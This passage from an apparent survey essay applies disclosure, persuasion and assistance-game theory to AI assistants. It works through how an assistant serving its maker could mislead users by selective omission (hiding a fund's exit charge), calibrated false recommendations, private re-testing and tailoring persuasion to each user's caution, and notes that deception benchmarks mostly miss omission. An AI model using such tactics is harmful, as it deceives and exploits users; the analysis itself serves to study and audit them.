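| The better attribute, user wary | 56% | 1.148 |
| The better attribute, user unwary | 75% | 1.125 |
| Both attributes | 50% | 1.167 |

Selection helps the wary user, who also learns something about the hidden attribute. The unwary user buys far more often but does no worse on average than if shown a random attribute, because the extra good purchases exactly offset the extra bad ones. They balance for any symmetric distribution if the best alternative is worth as much as an average product, as it is here, and for the uniform distribution whatever the alternative is worth. The result also depends on the price being fixed. A seller without competitors who can set a different price for each user will charge unwary users for value the product doesn't have.

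Hoffmann and colleagues find that requiring consent before sellers collect personal data can hurt wary users, because it lets sellers credibly promise not to disclose selectively, which deprives those users of the more informative message. They conclude that such rules help users only if competition is weak or lopsided, users are unwary, and sellers can personalise prices. Their comparison assumes that the user can take in only one attribute, but a chat usually has room for another sentence, so the last row of the table is often the fairer benchmark for an assistant.

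An assistant that learns preferences through dialogue gains the information it needs to choose which facts to withhold. Suppose it recommends a fund to the user who hopes to buy a flat in about six years. The fund has low yearly fees and steady returns but charges 5% on withdrawals in the first eight years. The assistant describes the fees and returns accurately but leaves out the exit charge. This omission would be harmless to someone saving for retirement in 30 years, but it hides the one fact that would have changed this user's mind. The assistant could identify that fact because the user had explained their plans.

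Checking each sentence for truth would not catch this omission, since every sentence is true. A checker would also have to know what evidence the assistant had and what this particular user wanted. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates fabrication from omission and from true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, and finds that current benchmarks overwhelmingly test for fabrication. One example is the grading rule in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which covers agents dealing with customers who may be owed a remedy. The rule counts an invented fee as a false claim, but not omission, steering or any true statement. This is a reasonable way to count lies, but an agent could score perfectly without ever telling customers about a refund they were owed.

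*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. Its criteria for service agents treat information as relevant if it would change or enable the user's next action. Under these criteria, an agent that mentions one option without indicating whether there are others has failed to disclose the options. By that standard, the answer should have included the exit charge. The grader must judge what would have changed the user's mind, which is harder than checking a fee. Comparing answers across users could help. If the exit charge appears in answers to people saving for 30 years but is missing from answers to people saving for six, the assistant's ignorance cannot explain the difference.

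### When users gain by proving facts about themselves

Users have evidence too. Someone shopping through a store's assistant could share a purchase history or link a bank account, and the store could use either to set a personal price. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) examines when sharing such evidence helps the buyer. It assumes the seller cannot tailor the product, so disclosure affects only the price.

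Suppose a single seller faces a user whose value for the product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without disclosure, the seller charges 0.50 and the user gains 0.125 on average. If the user can either prove their exact value or prove nothing, anyone who proves it pays that full amount and gains nothing, so everyone who values the product above the price for silent users stays silent. The seller's best price for silent users is then never below 0.50, so no user does better than without disclosure. In one equilibrium, the seller assumes that any silent user has a value of 1, so everyone reveals their value and pays it in full. This unraveling protected the user when the assistant held the evidence, but here it reduces the user's average gain to zero.

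Users can do better if they can prove a range. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues construct, users with values above 0.50 prove only that their value is above 0.50, those between 0.25 and 0.50 prove that range, and so on, halving each time. The seller charges the lowest value in each range, so a user with a value of 0.40 pays 0.25. Raising that price to 0.30 would lose the seller a fifth of the buyers in the range, which costs more than the higher price brings in. Users with values above 0.50 pay 0.50 as before, and almost everyone else gains. The average user's gain rises from 0.125 to 0.167, and the seller's revenue rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because every user now buys.

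Disclosure of ranges doesn't unravel into disclosure of exact values because the user with the lowest value in a range would pay the same price after proving that value. Users and sellers must settle on the same ranges, however. If a user proves some other range, the seller assumes the highest value in it and charges accordingly.

With competing sellers, all-or-nothing proof is enough to benefit users. Ali and colleagues place two sellers at −1 and 1 on a line, with the user somewhere between them. Distance measures how poorly a product suits the user, in the same units as the price. Without disclosure, both sellers charge 2, so a user at 0.8 buys from the nearer one, and price plus distance comes to 2.2. If this user proves their position only to the far seller, that seller cuts its price to 0 to make up for the distance. The near seller infers only that the user is somewhere between 0.5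 and 1, and charges 1 to keep them. The user's total falls to 1.2. Users near the middle reveal their position to both sellers and also pay less than before.

A user gains nothing by proving to a lone seller's assistant exactly how much they would pay, but when sellers compete, the user can gain by proving to one of them that they are hard to win over. Most of what people type into a chat proves nothing, so a seller can treat "my budget is $50" as cheap talk. Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could certify ranges without passing on the underlying data. A user's own assistant could do this if its maker had no stake in the sale. Beyond price, users may want to hide how easily they are persuaded, or reveal their needs if the seller can tailor the product to them.

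### When the user can only buy or not buy

Unraveling works when every small rise in the user's estimate helps the assistant, such as when the user is deciding how much to invest. But many decisions are yes or no. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study a receiver with a limited number of actions and a sender who cares only about which one the receiver takes.

Suppose the user will buy a fund only if its expected value is at least 0.7, and v is again uniform between 0 and 1. Under full disclosure, the assistant makes a sale 30% of the time. Suppose instead that whenever v is at least 0.4, the assistant proves only that. The expected value is then exactly 0.7, so the user buys, and sales double to 60%. An assistant with a fund worth 0.9 has no reason to prove more, because the user already buys. The user's average payoff falls from 0.745 under full disclosure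 to 0.70, which is what they would get without any advice.

Titova and Zhang show that every equilibrium must meet two conditions. In each state, the assistant must do at least as well as it would by proving the state exactly, and each action must be the user's best choice given what they can infer. These conditions are also sufficient for any outcome in which the state fully determines the user's action. The 30% and 60% outcomes both meet the conditions.

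Which of them to expect depends on how one selects an equilibrium. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that most of the literature selects the receiver's best equilibrium, which here would be full disclosure. It instead considers groups of sender types with evidence that no other type can produce. Assistants with funds worth at least 0.4 are such a group. Those with funds worth less than 0.7 gain from the vaguer proof, and the others lose nothing. The approach doesn't settle every case, because a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist.

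The 60% outcome is also the most the assistant could achieve by committing in advance to a reporting rule, as in Bayesian persuasion. Titova and Zhang find that, with two actions and a continuous range of states, a sender who cannot forge evidence can do as well as one who can commit. With only a few possible states, the best rule may require the sender to randomise between messages, in which case verifiable evidence alone generally cannot replace commitment.

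## Persuasion theory: an assistant whose reporting rule is fixed in advance

An assistant with documents about a fund can read them before deciding whether to show them. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead commits to a reporting rule before seeing the information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) derives the best reporting rule for the sender when the receiver knows that rule and updates by Bayes' rule. Because the reporting rule determines what each message means, babbling is no longer an equilibrium.

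### How to sell to 60% of users a fund that suits 30%

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers can describe an assistant that advises users about a fund. Suppose the fund suits 30% of the users who ask about it, and a user buys if they are at least 50% sure that it suits them. The maker's payoff is 1 if the user buys and 0 otherwise. Nobody buys without advice, and 30% buy if the assistant always discloses whether the fund suits them.

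The maker can double the number of buyers by having the assistant recommend the fund to every user it suits and to three in seven of those it doesn't. Out of 100 users, 30 then hear a correct recommendation and 30 a wrong one. Anyone who hears a recommendation is therefore 50% sure that the fund suits them, which is enough for them to buy. The other 40 are told not to buy and can be certain that this is right. So 60 users buy, although they all know the rule and know that the fund suits only 30 of the 100.

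The maker cannot do better, because a rational user's beliefs must average out to the prior (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). If more than 60 users heard the recommendation, they would be less than 50% sure, and none of them would buy.

Suppose a user who buys at belief μ gains μ − t, where t is the lowest belief at which they are willing to buy. Here t is 0.5, and under the maker's rule users buy at a belief of exactly 0.5, so they gain nothing and are no better off than they would be without the assistant. Full disclosure would have given them 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average.

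The example assumes that users buy when they are exactly indifferent. This assumption matters little here, since the maker could raise the belief to 0.51 and still sell to 59% of users. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that with finitely many states and actions, such ties don't affect the sender's payoff if every action that is optimal at some belief is the only optimal action at another belief.

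### The concave envelope

The same answer can be read off a graph. Let v(μ) be the maker's payoff when the user's belief is μ, which here is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A reporting rule splits the prior into several beliefs that average out to it, and the maker's payoff is the average of v at those beliefs. The most the maker can get is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below v. One can picture it as a string stretched over the top of the graph:

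V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

Here μ₀ is the prior and τ(μ) is the probability that the rule leaves the user with belief μ. In the fund example, the string rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5 and then stays flat, so V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5, and V(0.3) = 0.6. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses this framework to test how well language models persuade.

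The maker does best to reveal nothing if v is concave and everything if v is convex. The assistant with a 12-point bias towards stocks is in the convex case, so it would commit to reporting truthfully if it could. The fund example differs because buying is a yes-or-no decision. The maker gains nothing from making a user more than 50% sure that the fund suits them, so it has the assistant also recommend the fund to some users it doesn't suit.

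### Do fixed weights amount to commitment?

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how likely it is to give each possible answer, and they stay the same across conversations once the maker has deployed it. The assistant therefore does not revise its reporting rule when it finds that a fund is wrong for a particular user, and it can randomise, as the three-in-seven rule requires. It resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender more than a human broker does, since a broker can read the client's file and then decide what to say.

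But the maker can replace the weights or change the hidden instructions it places before each conversation. It may also know the state when it fixes the rule. A maker that knows its own fund is poor will take that into account when it trains the assistant to talk about the fund. The persuasion model fits better when the state is something that varies between conversations, such as whether the fund suits the user.

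The larger problem is that users do not know the rule. *Information Bargaining* (2025) divides commitment into two steps, choosing a rule and conveying it to the receiver, and fixed weights accomplish only the first. Sophisticated users who cannot inspect the rule treat a recommendation as cheap talk from a maker that gains from every sale. They ignore it, and sales fall from 60% to zero, so the maker would gain by letting users inspect the rule.

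If users naively take every recommendation at face value, the maker gains more from secrecy than from commitment, because an assistant that always recommends the fund sells it to all 100 users, who lose 0.2 each on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than persuasion does, so 60% is an upper limit even when commitment is doubtful, but only for users who update rationally.

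Some of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of real commitment rely on outside enforcement. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. For an assistant, the equivalent might be an auditor with access to the weights and hidden instructions, and penalties for changing them unannounced. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) instead has a language model explain its rule during the conversation. The listener needs this explanation to update their beliefs, but an assistant following a different rule could give the same one.

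Money can also enforce a rule. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), the sender can promise to give up a large sum if the outcome differs from the one it promised for that state. A maker bound by such a contract would have no reason to break it, if a court could later establish whether the fund had suited the user.

Commitment doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose users know that the maker secretly overrides the rule in 10% of conversations, always in favour of a recommendation. The maker can compensate by lowering the rule's rate of wrong recommendations from 43% to 37%. A recommendation then leaves users 50% sure, as before, and 60% of users still buy. This works until overrides reach three in seven conversations, after which no rule can make a recommendation credible. Lipnowski and colleagues study the general case in which the chance of such tampering is close to zero.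 They find that the sender's payoff is robust to tampering if it is unique without tampering.

### Judging the rule by its results

Users who cannot inspect the rule may still learn how often the assistant recommends funds, for example from a tester who asks it about hundreds of funds. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) calls a rule credible if the sender cannot gain by switching to another rule that produces the same overall mix of messages.

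Whether this helps depends on which sales the maker profits from most. Suppose a sale is worth 2 to the maker if the fund doesn't suit the user and 1 if it does, perhaps because high fees make a fund unsuitable. In 100 conversations, the three-in-seven rule earns the maker 30 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 90. If the assistant instead recommended only unsuitable funds, still 60 times, the maker would earn 120 and the statistics would look the same. Lin and Liu show that with these payoffs, which they take from an example about a used-car seller, the user learns nothing useful from the recommendations.

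If the payoffs are reversed, say because satisfied customers stay longer, the same switch lowers earnings from 90 to 60 and the rule is credible. A maker that earns the same from every sale neither gains nor loses by switching, so all its rules are credible by Lin and Liu's definition. That indifference is as fragile here as it was in the cheap-talk comparison of two funds.

The assistant might also follow its announced rule and then look for more evidence in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test but can run more in private and show only the results it likes. When users choose only whether to buy, the private tests do no damage, because users who hear a recommendation are already buying and those who hear "don't buy" know for certain that the fund is wrong for them.

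Having more than two options changes this. In an example by Dai and colleagues, the receiver has three actions, which we can read as investing nothing, $2,000 or $3,000. The user invests $2,000 if they are at least one-third sure that the fund is good and $3,000 if they are at least two-thirds sure. With a prior of 0.3, the best rule leaves 90% of users exactly one-third sure, so the average investment is $1,800, compared with $900 under full disclosure. But the assistant could then investigate further and report back only if the fund proves to be good, which would lead those users to invest $3,000. Users who suspect this treat the lack of further news as a bad sign, so their confidence falls below one-third and they invest nothing.

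Dai and colleagues prove that in such cases the sender cannot get its full commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run. If the receiver knows the maximum, the sender can run that many uninformative tests and show all the results to prove that it has hidden nothing. An assistant can repeat a search or an analysis with almost no effort, and users cannot count the attempts.

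Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, are more optimistic about the sender's prospects. Their sender makes no commitment, runs all its tests in private and chooses which results to show, but cannot fake them. Applied to the fund, their construction lets the assistant run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. The assistant repeats the same test as often as it can and shows one favourable result if it gets any. Suppose the test always passes a suitable fund and passes an unsuitable one three times in eleven. A single pass would normally make the user 61% sure that the fund is suitable. Because the user knows that the assistant may have tried several times, they lower this to exactly 50% and buy, so the maker still gets its 60% chance of a sale.

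Arieli and Stewart's main theorem covers many more cases, but it allows the user to disbelieve even conclusive proof if the proof is unexpected. When they rule out such disbelief, and the sender's motive does not depend on the state, their condition matches that of Dai and colleagues.

### When the maker knows how much convincing a user needs

So far, every user has bought the fund once they were at least 50% sure it suited them. Suppose instead that half of them still do, but the other half, the sceptics, need to be at least 80% sure. A sceptic might be someone who cannot afford to lose the deposit for a flat. The fund still suits 30% of each group, and users have no rival assistant whose advice they could compare.

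If the assistant can't tell the groups apart, it can aim its recommendation at either. A recommendation that leaves users 50% sure reaches 60% of them, but only the easily persuaded half of those buy, so total sales are 30%. One that leaves users 80% sure reaches 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of them, and all of those buy. The second rule is better for the maker, and no mixture of the two improves on it. It leaves easily persuaded users surer than they need to be to buy, which gives them a surplus of 0.375 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.1125.

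If the assistant knows each user's type, it can use the first rule for easily persuaded users and the second for sceptics. Average sales then rise to 48.75% and the surplus disappears.

| What the assistant does | Easily persuaded users who buy | Sceptics who buy | Average | Gain of an easily persuaded user | Gain of a sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses everything | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
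| Uses one rule, aimed at sceptics | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Uses one rule, aimed at the easily persuaded | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Knows each type and tailors the rule | 60% | 37.5% | 48.75% | 0 | 0 |

An easily persuaded user who is asked "how sure would you need to be?" therefore has a reason to pose as a sceptic, since doing so is worth 0.1125 to them and an honest answer is worth nothing. Sceptics have no reason to lie, because the rule meant for easily persuaded users would never make them sure enough to buy.

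### Menus that keep the answer honest

The maker could try to make it worthwhile for the user to state their type honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) describes a procedure in which the sender commits to a menu with one reporting rule for each type. The receiver states a type, and the sender then observes the state and sends a message using the rule for that type. A menu is incentive-compatible if each type expects at least as much from its own rule as from any other rule on the menu. The tailored rules in the example fail this test because one type expects 0 from its own rule and 0.1125 from another.

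To pass it, the maker has to make the sceptics' rule less attractive or the other rule more informative. If it withholds a fifth of the recommendations that sceptics would have received, only 30% of them buy. Posing as a sceptic is then worth only 0.09, so the maker can raise sales to easily persuaded users to as much as 42% without giving them a reason to lie. Sales rise by 4.5 points among easily persuaded users but fall by 7.5 points among sceptics, which lowers the average to 36%. Any menu of this kind does worse than the single rule aimed at sceptics.

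The trade becomes profitable once more than 62.5% of users are easily persuaded, but then the maker does best to give up on the sceptics altogether. If the share were 70%, the maker would sell to 42% of all users with a single rule aimed at the easily persuaded, compared with 37.5% under the other rule, and the easily persuaded would get no surplus. Sceptics therefore protect the easily persuaded as long as there are enough sceptics and the assistant can't tell who they are.

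Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, show that the failure of menus doesn't depend on these numbers. Their receiver chooses whether to act, and gains ω − r from acting, where ω is the state and r is the receiver's privately known type. Under any menu, each choice of rule gives the receiver a payoff that falls linearly as r rises. Each type picks the best line available, so the payoff is a convex function of type. It also lies between the payoffs from no disclosure and full disclosure. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that for each such function, there is a single rule that produces it, and that the function determines the sender's payoff, so a menu adds nothing.

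A stronger result holds when there are only two states, as in the fund example. The *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that every incentive-compatible menu is then equivalent to a single rule.

The best single rule is often upper censorship, in which the assistant reports poor and middling funds exactly but gives all funds above some threshold the same praise. Kolotilin and colleagues show that upper censorship is optimal for every distribution of states and every weight the sender puts on the receiver's interests if and only if the density of types is log-concave. The normal distribution meets this condition. The assistant discloses more when its objective is closer to the user's.

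These results mean that, in such yes-or-no choices, sophisticated users lose nothing when an assistant asks how cautious they are, because the maker can't profit from their answers while also giving them a reason to answer honestly. They do lose if the assistant infers their caution from evidence they don't control, such as past purchases. The last row of the table applies to naive users who answer truthfully without considering how the assistant will use the answer.

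Menus become useful to the maker when there are three or more options, such as buying nothing, a little or a lot. In an example from the supplement, the sender cares only about large purchases. It offers the less demanding type precise information about when a small purchase makes sense, and in return that type accepts a slightly broader "buy a lot" message. The more demanding type gains nothing from the extra precision, so it keeps its own rule. The sender could not achieve the same sales with a single rule. An assistant could similarly give cautious and bold users answers that are detailed in different ways, each more helpful than the other on the points that matter to that user.

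Asking the receiver to report a type also makes the maker's problem easier to solve. Castiglioni and colleagues note that with many possible types, finding a single rule that comes within any constant factor of the best one is NP-hard. When the receiver reports a type, standard software can find the best menu by solving a linear program of manageable size.

Users may have to make an effort to read the advice. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) extends the equivalence between menus and single rules to this case. It also finds that, under upper censorship, the sender reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none. The original fund example shows why. Users gain nothing from the three-in-seven rule, so they wouldn't read the answer if the effort reduced their payoff by even 0.03. To keep them reading, the assistant would have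 to make its recommendation reliable enough to be worth 0.03 to them, which lowers sales from 60% to 54%.

### Coarse messages that help the user

In the cases discussed so far, vague messages have benefited the assistant's maker. They can also help users who misjudge the evidence, even if the assistant and the users have the same objective.

Suppose a user should buy a fund whenever the chance that it suits them is above 50%, and the assistant's estimate of that chance is accurate. The user initially puts the chance at 30% and, because they distrust AI, moves only halfway towards any estimate the assistant gives. An estimate of 60% leaves them at 45%, so they wrongly decline. They buy only when the estimate is 70% or more. Now suppose the assistant says only whether its estimate is above 50%, and that the estimates above 50% average 75%. When told that the estimate is above 50%, the user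 moves halfway from 30% to 75%, which takes them to 52.5%, and they buy, as they should. Grouping the moderately good funds with the very good ones offsets the user's distrust.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) develops this idea for a sender who announces its rule in advance. If the sender knows what private impression the receiver has formed, and the receiver's beliefs are biased, some yes-or-no message always beats the full score. If the sender doesn't know the impression, the best cut-off for such a message is approximately the score at which someone with only the AI's information would change their decision. This holds when small shifts in the cut-off have little effect on who follows the advice and the people who follow it are similar to everyone else.

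In a test of the cut-off, 149 US loan specialists decided whether to approve real past loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Every specialist worked under all five conditions in random order. The recommended cut-off, derived from the theory, was 50.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The AI's full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
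| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the message at 50 than with the full score. The other two cut-offs did no better than the full score, so vagueness alone did not help. Everyone would have done better by following the AI, which would have led to correct decisions 82% of the time. The specialists' own judgement added no information to the score, so the experiment doesn't show how coarsening would affect decisions when people have information the AI lacks, as users usually do about their own plans.

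Dreyfuss and Hoong report that a concurrent study by Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from coarsening when online participants checked facts. The right cut-off may also differ between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong's statistical model would assign about 45% of the specialists a different cut-off, for a predicted gain of another 2.5 percentage points. An assistant that learned how its user reacts to advice could make this adjustment, but a self-interested maker could use the same knowledge to work out how much convincing the user needs.

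A user who sees only "I recommend this fund" can't tell which kind of vagueness it reflects, but an auditor who knows the states behind the recommendations can. Under the helpful 50% cut-off, an unbiased user who saw the exact estimate would buy every recommended fund, whereas under the three-in-seven rule, a user who knew what the assistant knows would refuse half of the recommended funds.

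## Models of the user telling the assistant what they want

In the persuasion models, some users gained by hiding how much convincing they needed. They would have no reason to hide it if the assistant had no objective other than the user's. AI researchers have studied this case separately, starting with robots that help people with physical tasks.

### An assistant with the user's own goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A user and a robot act in the same surroundings and receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s describes the surroundings, a_H and a_R are the user's and the robot's actions, and θ is the user's preference type, which only the user knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities after each of the user's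 actions.

In their example, the user makes two office items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, and the robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. One of each is worth 1.00 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, so the user gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best equilibrium, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55) makes one of each, whereas a user who thought only about their own two items would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each over almost the same range, so the user's three possible messages (two paperclips, two staples or one of each) are nearly enough.

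The user's action is therefore also a message. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games. In the solutions to larger games, the user teaches and the robot interprets the user's actions as teaching.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recast the assistance game as a signalling game. The user sends messages stating preferences between options, and the robot acts on what it learns. They prove that the user has no incentive to lie. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the bias is zero. The user and the robot share a payoff, so neither can gain by departing from a pair of strategies that maximizes it.

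### Agreeing on what a message means

Two sides can share a goal and still not know how to interpret each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed the best pair of strategies as if both sides had agreed on it before the user learned θ. They call such prior agreement infeasible in reality and leave open how two independent parties would arrive at matching strategies.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a user and a robot are building one of two shapes from toy blocks, and each has one block left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 20% probability to the user wanting the wide shape.

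A literal robot assumes that the user picks at random among the placements that fit their shape. It therefore expects a user who wants the wide shape to always start with a block at the side, and a user who wants the tall shape to do so half the time. Seeing a block at the side raises the robot's probability of "wide" from 20% to only 33%, so it adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user starts with a block on top, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape. Either way, a user who wants the wide shape cannot get it. If the robot's initial probability of "wide" is b, a block at the side can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one-half whenever b is under one-third.

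A pragmatic robot assumes that the user considers how the robot will interpret each choice. A user who wanted the tall shape would put a block on top because that is unambiguous, so the robot infers that a block at the side means "wide". Every user can then get the shape they want without giving anything up. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal equilibrium if every goal has its own signals and sending them does not reduce the user's payoff. The office-supplies game does not meet these conditions, because the user at 0.49 had to give up 0.02.

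The pragmatic reading helps only if the user follows the same convention. With the 20% starting probability, the pair completes the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| User makes any placement that fits | 80% | 60% |
| User chooses placements as signals | 80% | 100% |

The 60% arises because four in five users want the tall shape, and half the time they put their block at the side, which the pragmatic robot takes to mean "wide". The top-left and bottom-right cells are both equilibria, but a robot that moves from the first to the second before its users do makes things worse. Other researchers had already warned that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the user. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot still responds more to what users do and so gives them more control, which is true for users who learn the convention.

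The same problem can arise in a chat when an assistant infers from "fairly cautious" that the user considered "very cautious" and rejected it. That inference would be right if the user chose the words carefully, but not if they typed the first phrase that came to mind.

The user and the assistant may also develop a convention over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a user and an assistant who start without a shared language and play T rounds. In each round, the user has some preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then learn the payoff. The paper compares their performance with that of the best pair of fixed strategies in hindsight.

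Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods that guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark's total payoff, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). At that rate, halving the shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides start with a shared code that maps sequences of user actions to assistant strategies, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in every such game, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. This limit applies to the worst case, and many games will go better.

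Their methods succeed because the user rarely changes strategy while the assistant adapts quickly. But the user has to compute a plan for both sides and then follow the user's half of it, which few people would do. The theorem therefore shows what is possible between ideal learners, but we can infer little from it about how fast a real user and assistant come to understand each other.

### Exaggerating to get past a reluctant assistant

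Makers also train assistants to avoid certain outputs, even ones a user would like. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models this as delegated search. Only the user knows their taste, and only the assistant knows which options exist. The user declares a taste u′, and the assistant returns the option x that maximizes u′(x) − γ(x), where γ is a penalty the maker sets.

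In one example, a user wants help with an email. Emails score between 0 and 1 on humour and on professionalism. The user's taste is a weight on each quality, and the squares of the two weights add up to 1, so equal weights are about 0.71 each. Suppose the user's true weight on humour is 0.79, which makes the weight on professionalism about 0.61.

A purely funny email is worth 0.79 to this user, and a purely professional one is worth 0.61. If these are the only possible emails, an honest user gets the professional one, because the assistant subtracts a penalty of 0.20 from the funny one, which leaves 0.59. The user gains by exaggerating, because declaring any weight on humour above 0.80 produces the funny email.

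Now suppose the assistant can also write two other emails. One is middling, with a score of 2/3 on both counts and a penalty of 0.25. The other is fully professional and half funny, with a penalty of 0.35. The results for the same user are as follows:

| Declared weight on humour | If only the two extremes exist | If all four emails exist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Professional, worth 0.61 | Professional and half funny, worth 1.01 |
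| 0.79 (the truth) | Professional, worth 0.61 | Middling, worth 0.94 |
| 0.90 | Funny, worth 0.79 | Funny, worth 0.79 |

A user who believes that only the two extremes exist might declare 0.90. They would get the email they were aiming for and never learn that honesty would have produced a better one. Exaggerating only to 0.81 would have produced the same middling email as the truth. To get the best email, this user has to understate their taste for humour by declaring a weight between 0.70 and 0.74.

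Immorlica and colleagues note that a user who knew all the options and penalties, and could describe any taste, could cancel the penalty exactly by declaring u + γ. A user who can only ask for "more humour" or "less humour" cannot do this. But users in their model can recognise a good option when they see it, so asking for several different drafts before insisting on a joke would probably help more than exaggerating.

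### Steering a system that measures engagement

Some systems learn more from how long users engage than from what they say. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose behaviour is a misleading guide to their interests. A deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The system offers whatever it predicts will keep the user engaged longest.

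One example is a user who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose they listen for 30 minutes on average when they accept the singer and 10 minutes when they accept calm music. If they always accept, the system will keep playing the singer. Calm music is the better choice for the system only if the user accepts the singer less than a third of the time, because a third of 30 minutes is 10.

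Refusing a distracting song leaves the user in silence, which may be worse. In a simplified version of the model, suppose the singer is worth 1 to the user per item and calm music 2, and the system switches after three refusals. Let γ be the weight the user puts on the next item relative to the current one. Refusing three times is worthwhile only if 2γ³ is greater than 1, so γ must exceed 0.79. Shirali proves that a threshold of this kind exists for each type of user. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the system, while the others end up serving its objective. Users who want the singer make steering harder, because they influence what the system plays by default.

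A button that does nothing except signal a lack of interest could help the system identify uninterested users sooner. In the simplified version, cutting the number of refusals from three to one would lower the required γ from 0.79 to 0.50. Pressing the button has to be a slight nuisance, or users who are interested would press it too.

Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mostly validates people's feelings may keep them talking longer while delaying their progress. The user can decide whether to open the chat but has less control over when to close it. Shirali assumes that the decision to open the chat is fully rational and that the system correctly infers users' habits from its data. A person who sometimes opens the chat on impulse would presumably find the system harder to steer.

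### Users who are unsure what they want

The models so far assume that users know their own preferences, at least on reflection. Many users do not, and Ellis and Huang (2026) found that people also struggle to put their preferences into written instructions. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person forced to choose between two options they cannot compare may pick at random and choose differently next time. This looks irrational to an assistant that assumes the person has a complete ranking. Benavoli and colleagues argue that assistants should allow for incomplete preferences and track their own uncertainty about the user, so that they defer to the user when unsure.

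Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, model an investor who learns their own preference by talking to an AI adviser. The investor is either a stock type, whose ideal investment is x₁, or a bond type, whose ideal is x₀. The adviser knows both numbers, but neither side knows the type. The investor puts the probability of being a stock type at p, and the adviser puts it at p̂. The adviser recommends

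m = p̂x₁ + (1 − p̂)x₀

This is sincere advice, without the exaggeration in Crawford and Sobel's model. If p̂ equals p, the investor should follow it. Otherwise the investor would prefer px₁ + (1 − p)x₀ and has to estimate it from the single number m. Correcting the recommendation in this way is called debiasing.

The correction is imperfect because the investor cannot tell which of the two ideals made the recommendation high or low. Suppose x₁ and x₀ are independent and each has a variance of 1. The investor's target then has variance p² + (1 − p)², the recommendation has variance p̂² + (1 − p̂)², and their covariance is pp̂ + (1 − p)(1 − p̂). Subtracting the part of the target's variance that the recommendation explains leaves the debiasing cost:

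(p − p̂)² / (p̂² + (1 − p̂)²)

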